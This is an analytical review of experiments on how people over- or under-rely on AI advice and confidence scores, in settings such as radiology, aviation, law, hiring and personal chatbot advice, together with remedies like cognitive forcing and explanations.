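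Since every recommendation carried a label, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them. It also can't show how they would have responded to percentages.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Real confidence scores are more often somewhat too high or too low than exactly backwards. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of error in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, and got about 65% right before seeing a simulated system's answer and confidence score.

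The system was right on 70% of the photographs in every version, but the researchers randomly assigned participants to a version with an average confidence score of 60%, 70% or 80%. Everyone practised on ten photographs and answered questions about the system, then judged 30 more photographs without learning which answers were right.

In the first experiment, participants received no information about the quality of the scores. In the second, before practising, they read whether the system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned whether each practice answer was right, and saw the system's overall accuracy at the end.

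| Information and average score | Adoption | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 60% | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| None, 70% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| None, 80% | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| Description and feedback, 60% | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| Description and feedback, 70% | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
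| Description and feedback, 80% | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

Adoption measures how often people switched to the system's answer, and misuse measures how often they switched to a wrong one. Disuse is the share of the system's right answers that people didn't switch to. The high disuse rates seem to include photographs on which the person was already right and had no reason to switch. Someone who gets 65% of photographs right alone can't have a disuse rate much below 65%. If so, people in the first experiment corrected about three-quarters of the mistakes they could have corrected when the average confidence score was 70%, but only about half when it was 60%.

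In the first experiment, each extra ten points of stated confidence raised adoption by 13 to 17 points, although the system was no more accurate. Scores that were too high led people to accept more wrong answers, and scores that were too low led them to miss right ones. Both errors cut the gain in accuracy from about 12 points to about 7. People still did better with any version than alone. No group saw the system's answers without scores, so it isn't clear whether bad scores were worse than none.

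Only 29% of participants with the underconfident system and 26% of those with the overconfident one described it correctly, and most thought its confidence was about right. They saw just ten photographs and got no feedback, so they had little chance of discovering that a system reporting 80% confidence was right 70% of the time.

Exaggerated scores might still help if people would otherwise give good advice too little weight. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) presents early evidence that showing an AI system as more confident than it is can improve people's decisions, even if its original scores were well calibrated. If a user treats every well-calibrated 80% as if it were 65%, showing her a higher number could bring her estimate closer to 80%.

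That can be consistent with the photograph experiment, where the system was only about five points more accurate than the participants, so they had little underreliance to correct. Exaggeration could help more when the difference in accuracy is larger. But the right amount depends on how much each user discounts the score, and someone who takes it literally will be misled. Users might also learn to discount exaggerated scores over time.

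### Why telling people about bad scores didn't help

With the description and feedback, about three-quarters of participants recognized that their system was overconfident or underconfident. People with the overconfident system followed its wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of its right answers. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, about the same as the 7.2-point gain without the information.

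Learning about the scores seems to have lowered people's opinion of the answers too. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the overconfident system's predictions was 5.2 without the information and 4.4 with it, although the predictions were equally good. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI system partly as they would a coworker, who can seem arrogant when overconfident or unskilled when lacking confidence.

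People seem to have taken inaccurate confidence scores as a sign of a bad adviser, whether the scores were too high or too low. The best evidence comes from the underconfident system. Someone who learns that a system is right more often than it reports should accept more of its advice. Yet adoption rose only from 40.5% to 44.9%, which could easily be due to chance, and average trust in the system's predictions was lower than in the first experiment.

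The wording may also have made people overcorrect for the overconfident system. The description gave the example of an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the gap in the experiment was only 10. A participant who subtracted 20 points from the system's average score of 80% would estimate its accuracy at 60%, below her own accuracy of about 65%, and would have good reason to keep her own answers. The feedback should have limited this mistake by showing how accurate the system was.

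These comparisons are less reliable than those within each experiment, because the researchers ran the second experiment after the first and didn't randomly assign people to one or the other. People also received the description and the feedback together, so their effects can't be separated. Telling someone that a system is overconfident, without any feedback, might work better or worse.

### Users' confidence moves towards the system's

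A user who compares an AI system's confidence score with her own confidence needs the two to be independent. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that they may not be. In their experiment, 270 people in the United States each made 120 predictions about income and reported how sure they were of each one. They made the first 40 alone, the next 40 with an AI system and the last 40 alone. The system was right 80% of the time, and its confidence scores averaged 80.4%.

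During the middle stage, people's average confidence in their own answers moved 0.42 standard deviations closer to the system's, even though they answered each question before seeing the system's answer to it. The gap widened a little after the system was removed, but was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. The pattern was much the same whether the system advised people, worked with them as an equal or made the decision while they watched.

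People's accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout, so most of them had no reason to become more confident. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident, but their confidence was still lower than the system's, so moving towards the system's level took them further from their own accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident with confidence higher than the system's, so the same movement would have brought them closer to their accuracy.

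This drift can distort a user's comparison between her own confidence and the system's. Suppose she knows she is right 65% of the time on a certain kind of question. She should accept an answer with an accurate confidence score of 75%. But after weeks of seeing scores around 85%, she may feel 80% sure of her own answers and start rejecting answers scored at 75%. In the experiment, people whose confidence matched their accuracy less well tended to reject more of the system's correct predictions, though this was only a correlation.

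People's confidence moved less toward the system's when they learned after each question whether they had been right. With this feedback, the gap between their confidence and the system's did not clearly differ between the first and last stages. Seeing their own mistakes gave them a better guide to their ability than the system's scores did.

The experiment had no group that worked with the system without seeing its scores, so some people might have become surer because they had practised or had help. The researchers reply that some participants who started out surer than the system became less sure. But some people who report unusually high confidence in one stage will report less in the next by chance, so this isn't strong evidence that the scores lowered their confidence.

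*The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which 458 participants classified images without AI advice, with advice alone, or with advice and the system's certainty. Advice could make people more overconfident, but showing the certainty reduced this effect. One possible explanation is that people's confidence follows the certainty the system displays. Scores that reveal real doubt could then make users more cautious, while scores well above users' own accuracy could make them overconfident.

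### After confident errors

Participants in the photograph experiment never saw the right answers, so they couldn't react to a system that had been confidently wrong. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied that reaction with a betting game. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with an AI system's answer and confidence score. They bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, then learned the result and won or lost their bet.

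The simulated system was normally right 70% of the time. It gave right answers confidence scores between 45% and 85%, and wrong answers scores between 20% and 55%. One group saw only these normal answers. Another group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more normal answers.

The five confident errors lowered the average bet from about 7 cents to 5, and people also became worse at judging when the system was right. They later recovered much of this ability but continued to bet less. The researchers repeated the experiment with different numbers of confident errors.

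| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | After question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | After question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

People who had seen five confident errors were eventually correct in 90% of their judgements, nearly as often as people who had seen none. At that accuracy, a 10-cent bet would have earned them 8 cents on average, but they bet only about 5 cents. Some caution makes sense for people who dislike losing money, but people who had seen no confident errors bet more.

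Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the system. But people were betting on their own judgement of each answer, including when they thought the answer was wrong. So a low bet could mean that they doubted the system, their own reading of its scores, or both.

Trust recovered more slowly in the betting game than in the legal cases in Kahr's experiment, where it recovered quickly after errors. One reason could be that confident errors also make people distrust the scores, which they need to tell later right answers from wrong ones. The betting game lasted less than seven minutes on average, though, so "slow" here means dozens of questions rather than weeks.

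Five right answers with very low confidence scores also lowered people's later bets, but by less than five confident errors did. People earned 4.2 cents per question after the low-confidence right answers, compared with 4.0 after the confident errors and 5.2 in the group that saw neither. Confident errors on one type of question, such as mathematics, also reduced bets on another type, such as trivia, though by less.

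Participants who saw only normal answers seem to have learned to use the confidence scores about as well as anyone could, though they had the advantage of seeing the result after every question. The scores weren't strictly calibrated, since every normal answer scored above 55% was right, but they separated right answers from wrong ones very well. Someone who accepted every answer scored at 45% or more and rejected the rest would be correct about 91% of the time. Participants were correct 92% of the time.

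### When a score helps people choose

The example of the doctor with 200 X-rays can show how different faults in a confidence score affect decisions. She still reads 70 of the 100 X-rays in each group correctly, and she accepts the system's answer whenever its score is above 70%.

| Scores shown for the two groups | System's right answers | Answers she accepts | Her final right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
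| 80% and 60% | 80 and 60 | first group | 150 |
| 90% and 75% | 80 and 60 | both groups | 140 |
| 65% and 55% | 80 and 60 | neither group | 140 |
| 80% and 60% | 70 and 70 | first group | 140 |

In the second and third rows, the scores still put the two groups in the right order, but they are too high or too low for her to tell which answers are better than her own, so she accepts every answer or none. The effect was milder in the photograph experiment because real people don't all switch at the same score.

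Feedback could solve her problem in these two rows. If she learned that the system was right on only 60% of the answers it scored at 75%, she could move her cut-off to 80% and get back to 150 right answers. Participants in the betting game learned a cut-off of this kind. No cut-off would help her in the last row, where the score is unrelated to whether an answer is right.

She also needs to judge her own accuracy correctly. If seeing the first row's scores made her 85% sure of her own answers when only 70% of them were right, she would reject both groups of recommendations and miss the ten additional X-rays she could have read correctly by using the scores.

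## Overtrust in professional work and everyday decisions

Most of the experiments described so far asked members of the public to judge things like house prices, football scores or strangers' incomes, often with a few cents at stake. A radiologist has years of training, and a patient can sue her for missing a tumour, so she may watch more closely for an AI adviser's mistakes. She may also trust it less than it deserves.

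To judge whether an adviser does more harm than good, you need to know how people perform with correct advice, with incorrect advice and with no advice. Few studies of professionals report all three.

### Automated aids in the cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave some participants in a simulated flight a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and participants without it monitored the systems better. Those who had it made errors of omission, missing events when it didn't alert them, and errors of commission, following its recommendations when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

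Those instruments were in view, so a lack of information can't explain the errors. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) quotes Skitka's group's explanation that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other evidence or to work through all the evidence they have. But the participants were students, so the experiment can't show whether professional pilots would make the same errors.

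### Wrong suggestions to doctors reading scans

More than 80% of doctors now use AI, 17% of them for diagnosis, according to American Medical Association figures cited by Digital Health Insights. An earlier systematic review, *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), found that wrong advice from clinical decision-support systems raised the risk of an incorrect decision by about 26%. A doctor who would have made 20 mistakes in 100 such cases without the advice would make about 25 with it.

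Some later experiments found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting categories, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

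*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested a different kind of error, in which the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI, which had made this error on some of the scans. The table shows how often readers chose the right category in the mammogram study, and how often they rated the falsely marked brain scans as unremarkable.

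| Readers' experience | Mammograms: right suggestion | Mammograms: wrong suggestion | Brain scans: no AI | Brain scans: false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the right category for fewer than half of the mammograms when the suggestions were wrong. The very experienced readers of brain scans showed no change. One possible reason for the difference is that a mark on a scan gives an expert a spot to examine, while a suggested category doesn't show what it is based on. Each percentage for the brain scans also comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a small effect on the experts.

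The mammogram figures don't show whether the radiologists would have done better alone, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones. Let r be a reader's accuracy with right advice, w her accuracy with wrong advice and u her accuracy with no advice. The aid improves her average accuracy only if its error rate is below

(r − u) / (r − w)

Suppose, as an invented figure, that the inexperienced readers would have got 70% right without suggestions. The aid would then make no difference to their overall accuracy at an error rate of (79.7 − 70) / (79.7 − 19.8), or about 16%. At the experiment's 30% error rate, they would get about 62% right, which is worse than without the aid. At 5%, they would get about 77% right, assuming they didn't trust the aid more because it was seldom wrong.

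Studies that report both gains and harms suggest the gains can be large. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below its level without AI. The "ten times" must refer to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that an AI assistant in pathology improved readers' overall performance even though they followed its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

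AI advice can also make doctors more confident in a reading without prompting them to re-examine the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their mammogram readings after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, they gave various reasons, such as the AI having pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

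Errors of this kind have affected patients' treatment. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of heart recordings in which an automated reading had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners, which can have serious side effects.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

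AI that reads medical scans usually gives a category or marks a spot, but a language model can give a whole diagnosis with reasons. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify*, planned a randomised trial to see whether doctors would defer to a model's mistakes. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references, but didn't have to.

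Half the doctors received the model's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of them. Three assessors who didn't know which group each doctor was in then scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given recommendations with errors added scored 73.3%. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

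These averages include the three cases in which nobody had altered the advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 29 points, and doctors given flawed advice would still have correctly diagnosed roughly 62% of those cases. The errors would then have misled them in a little under three in ten of the flawed cases. That rate is serious in a hospital, but much lower than the mammogram study found among inexperienced radiologists.

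The trial shows that wrong AI advice can still mislead doctors who have had AI training. It can't show how much the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with half-wrong AI advice than they would have with none.

An earlier example, from 2023, suggests why such errors are hard to catch. Schwartz and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. Its plan looked thorough, but it called for starting HIV drugs as soon as possible, which a clinical trial had found to increase deaths. They then asked GPT-4 to assess the plan, and it approved. Both models are now old, but a doctor from another specialty who used GPT-4 as a check would have become more confident in a dangerous plan.

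### Experts who ignore good advice

Doctors also reject advice that would help them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial that included the comparison Qazi's trial lacked. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the results. Fifty doctors, with a median of three years in practice, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use conventional resources, and half could also use a language model.

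| Who diagnosed the cases | Score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without the model | 74% (median) |
| Doctors with the model | 76% (median) |
| The model alone | 16 points above doctors without it |

The two-point difference between the groups of doctors could easily be due to chance. If the doctors had copied answers as good as the model's own, they would have gained about 16 points. The researchers may have got better answers from the model than the doctors did, for example by giving it more of the case, in which case the doctors had fewer good answers to ignore. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors accept whatever a chatbot tells them.

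Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem among professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. AI predictions did not uniformly improve the radiologists' diagnoses, partly because they gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. When the two agree, this second mistake has the opposite effect and makes doctors more confident than they should be.

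The medical reference service epocrates reports that aversion to algorithmic advice is strongest among decision-makers with high expertise. This fits the knee-scan study described earlier, in which radiologists mostly kept their wrong answers when the advice was right. epocrates also describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. The meta-analysis probably compared each combination with whichever of the two did better alone, so the worse results don't necessarily mean that people would have done better without AI.

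Experts can have good reasons to be wary of AI advice. A hospital doctor may have information about the patient that the model lacks, and she remains responsible if the model is wrong. Written cases leave out most of that information, so they can make her caution look less sensible than it would be on a ward.

Some evidence also comes from real consultations. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on others, and the two sets of notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

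The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. It is good evidence that they did not copy the reports wholesale in ways that changed their writing or decisions. But if the reports usually matched what the doctors would have written anyway, they could have copied the conclusions without it showing in their notes. The notes would also look the same if the doctors had barely read the reports, which would be underreliance if the reports were useful.

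### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have relied on language models and made errors that a simple search would have exposed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer with about 30 years of experience used ChatGPT to find precedents for a passenger's claim against an airline, and the resulting brief cited court decisions that didn't exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it answered yes. In June 2023, the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000, partly because the lawyers had stood by the decisions after the court questioned them.

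This check was clearly worth making by the bookkeeper's rule, because looking up a case takes minutes and nearly always reveals whether it exists, while citing a false one can ruin a lawyer's reputation. This lawyer apparently thought the check unnecessary, or thought he had made it by asking ChatGPT. High stakes therefore don't lead people to check for a kind of error they don't realise is possible.

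Many similar cases have followed, and the legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of them. The database shows that the problem recurs, but it can't show how often lawyers overtrust AI without a count of all the filings prepared with it. A thousand filings with invented citations would be 10% of 10,000 such filings but 0.01% of ten million. The database also leaves out invented citations that nobody checked, and it can grow because judges check citations more carefully. Nor does it record how many good precedents lawyers found with the same tools.

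### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials and recruiters may judge advice about people partly by whether it fits what they already believe about them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for the tendency to adopt algorithmic advice when it matches one's stereotypes and to resist it otherwise. It differs from automation bias, in which people defer to a machine whatever it recommends.

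In two experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third study, with Dutch civil servants, did not find this pattern, called selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory government algorithm, which may have made officials more alert to bias.

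Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, tested the idea in hiring. Their 260 participants, nearly all raised in Germany, rated eight male applicants for each of two jobs with help from what they believed was a hiring algorithm. For half the participants, the algorithm scored equally qualified applicants about equally. For the rest, it scored applicants with Turkish names and appearance 10 points lower on a 100-point scale than equally qualified German applicants. Participants could change every score.

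People who saw the biased scores changed them more than people who saw fair scores did, but the difference in average changes suggests that they removed only about 4 points of the 10-point disadvantage. They made their largest corrections for the manager's job, perhaps because they understood it better than the software developer's.

When the researchers asked directly, 54 of the 130 people who saw biased scores (42%) reported a bias in favour of German applicants. Fifteen of the 130 who saw fair scores reported the same bias. If 15 people in the biased group would also have reported bias anyway, only 39 of the other 115, about a third, detected it. Some of the rest probably corrected individual scores without realising that the errors had a pattern.

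The evidence for selective adherence in this experiment is weak. People with more negative feelings about Turkish people were less likely to report the bias, but these feelings explained only about 5% of the variation in who reported it. The researchers also compared three measures of participants' attitudes with the size of their changes in each of the two hiring rounds. Only one of these six correlations was statistically significant, and it was small. With six tests, there is about a one in four chance of at least one such result even if attitudes make no difference. (This assumes the tests are independent.)

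Most participants had no experience of human resources, and no real jobs depended on their ratings. Professional recruiters might notice more, or might be too busy to examine each score. The experiment also had no group that rated applicants without an algorithm, so it can't show whether people given biased scores decided less fairly than they would have alone.

Police officers seem to use advice in a similar way. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch officers tried a realistic mock system for predicting crime, and trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Explanations had no effect on their trust. So these officers didn't trust the system blindly, but officers who follow only advice they already agree with gain little from a good system, and a fair system can't correct their prejudices.

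### Acting on personal advice from chatbots

People also take chatbots' advice about their own lives, where they know the circumstances better than any adviser and will bear the consequences. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* summarises a report by Anthropic on how people ask its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Some users asked about medication doses or infant care, and some told Claude they couldn't afford professional help.

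*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them after two weeks, and the share was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

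The conversations had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversations. This result is stronger evidence than the self-reported 75% because the trial compared randomly assigned groups. People may misremember or exaggerate what they did, and some had probably already planned to do what GPT-4o recommended.

The 75% figure also doesn't measure overreliance. Most of the advice may have been sensible, and following advice to exercise more can be reasonable even if it doesn't make someone measurably happier within weeks. To show overreliance, the researchers would have needed to know which advice was bad and whether people followed it as readily as the good advice.

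*Tailored to you* cites work by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI system when it gave bad justifications. The paper notes that this suggests people don't follow AI advice blindly. But a bad moral argument may be easier to notice than a wrong dose in a well-written answer.

Medical answers seem harder for lay people to judge. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants couldn't tell doctors' answers from a language model's. They preferred the AI-generated answers and rated even the low-accuracy ones about as highly as the doctors'.

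People can prefer an adviser without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred AI advice to human advice, but neither kind changed their behaviour when that behaviour had incentives attached.

### Conditions in which overtrust recurs

Errors are hard to catch in clinics when an aid is generally reliable and the workload is heavy, much as they were in Parasuraman's flight simulation. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, add that people are least likely to catch errors at the end of a shift, and that clinicians are most prone to accept a machine's guidance without further checks when it advises that a case is normal. If that advice is wrong, the doctor has a reason to move on to the next patient, whereas a false alarm would at least give her something to examine,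 as it did for the expert readers of brain scans.

According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both lay people and doctors deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. Doctors deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first. This may help explain why the radiologists who had already recorded their own reading of each knee scan made so little use of good advice.

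People also defer more when advice is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* is an exception, because he relied on citations he could easily have checked. Junior staff and people working outside their specialty are more likely to agree with wrong output, but expertise and warnings offer only partial protection. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even though they had heard the system was unreliable.

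Experiments can exaggerate the total harm from overtrust while understating how readily people accept each error. Researchers insert many errors to study them, and participants who notice several become more careful. Suppose doctors in an experiment read 1,000 scans with an aid that is wrong on 300. If they follow half of its errors, they make 150 mistakes. In a busy clinic, a better aid might be wrong on 30 of 1,000 scans. Even if doctors followed 80% of its errors, they would make 24 mistakes.

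## What reduces overreliance, and at what cost

A hospital could end overreliance by switching off its AI adviser, but its doctors would also lose the correct advice. Milder remedies can have the same drawback. Hedged wording makes people reject some correct answers, and people who learned that a system was overconfident also trusted its correct answers less. The value of a remedy depends on how much wrong advice people stop accepting, how much correct advice they reject because of it, how much time it takes, and whether people will put up with it.

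### Making people think first

A doctor who sees "fracture, 80%" as soon as she opens an X-ray can accept the AI's answer without looking closely at the film. Cognitive forcing interrupts this, for example by making her wait or give her own answer first. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples of its older forms.

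In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three kinds of forcing with AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient.

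| Result | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people accept wrong advice a quarter less often, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The system was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have made people reject some right advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also reports this effect. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the replacement as well as the ingredient, people followed wrong suggestions 30% of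 the time with immediate advice and 26% with forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to the day of a doctor who reads 100 scans. A button would add almost no time, and the three kinds of forcing did not clearly differ in their effects, though the experiment could have missed a small difference. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not as more difficult.

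Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding thought with people who enjoy it less. They concluded that forcing mostly helped the first group, but this depends on the measure. When the system was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. Only the first group got clearly better at the whole task, including the replacement. That group also liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, so the people these designs help most may be the most likely to turn them off.

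Later results are mixed. Ren's reflection prompt cut students' acceptance of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations by more than a third. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

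Forcing is also harder to apply outside multiple-choice questions, which *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) says most studies of overreliance have used. A manager who asks a chatbot to draft a report can't easily give her own answer first, because writing the draft is the work she wants to avoid. She could list the main points first, but that wouldn't help her notice a wrong figure on page three.

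### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

People tend to follow advice when they are unsure of their own answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, examined 206 cases in which 27 students disagreed with an AI system about a visual puzzle. Students with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched to the system's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest confidence. The researchers looked for this association after the experiment, and it does not measure the effect of a remedy. It suggests that people may reject right advice when they are too sure of themselves and accept wrong advice when they are too unsure.

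Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, ran three studies on whether matching people's confidence more closely to their accuracy would help. In all three, participants predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In the first, 94 people made 20 predictions with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. People whose confidence matched their accuracy less well made more mistakes, both after right advice (a correlation of 0.40) and after wrong advice (0.34). But someone who is bad at the task could be both overconfident and often wrong, so this doesn't show that poor calibration caused the mistakes.

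The second study, which involved no AI advice, tested three ways of improving calibration. Some of the 241 participants had to name details that pointed to the opposite answer and explain why they might be wrong. Others could bet up to ten coins on each prediction. A third group first made 20 extra predictions, learning after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been too sure or not sure enough.

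| Method | Calibration | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for the opposite | better | better | felt more complex and demanding |
| Betting | no clear change | better | needs something to bet |
| Feedback | better | better | an extra session, and cases with known answers |

People with no training were the worst calibrated, but they rated their own calibration higher than people in the feedback and opposite-answer groups rated theirs. Asking users whether they know their limits is therefore a poor way to find out who needs help.

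In the third study, 117 people worked with an AI system that showed its confidence, and about half had the feedback training first. The trained group made fewer mistakes when the system was right, but not clearly fewer when it was wrong. By Ma and colleagues' measures, the training therefore reduced underreliance but didn't clearly reduce overreliance. Trained people more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the system's. This helped when the system's confidence was high on right answers and low on wrong ones, and hurt when it was the other way round.

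Even the fall in underreliance may have come mostly from people learning to predict incomes, which is useful, rather than learning to use advice better. The measure counts every wrong final answer after right advice, so it falls whenever people improve at the task itself. The trained group had practised on 20 extra cases with answers, and their first predictions were right 78% of the time, more often than the system's. When they initially disagreed with the system, their final answers weren't clearly more accurate than the untrained group's.

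### Making advice easier to check

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, they should check more often when checking is easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* similarly describes forcing as a change in how much effort a decision takes. A designer can instead try to make mistakes easier to find.

According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, tracing a route drawn through a maze is quicker than finding one. A paragraph on why a painting is genuine doesn't save effort in this way unless the reader is an art historian. *AI Watchdog* also describes a data analysis tool that split the work into smaller goals and assumptions, which users could edit, and this made them better at checking and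 correcting the output. Showing people part of an AI system's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more.

The information that helps people check advice seems to depend on the task. In Cohen and colleagues' second study, 100 students each tried to find the missing panel in ten visual puzzles. The AI system got six right. Students without help got 24.6% right, and those who saw the system's answers got between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else they saw. Probabilities for each option, a written explanation and a heat map made no clear difference.

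The third study used logic questions from the American law school admission test, and the AI again answered six of ten correctly. The table shows the results for its four groups of 20 students.

| What students saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
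| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

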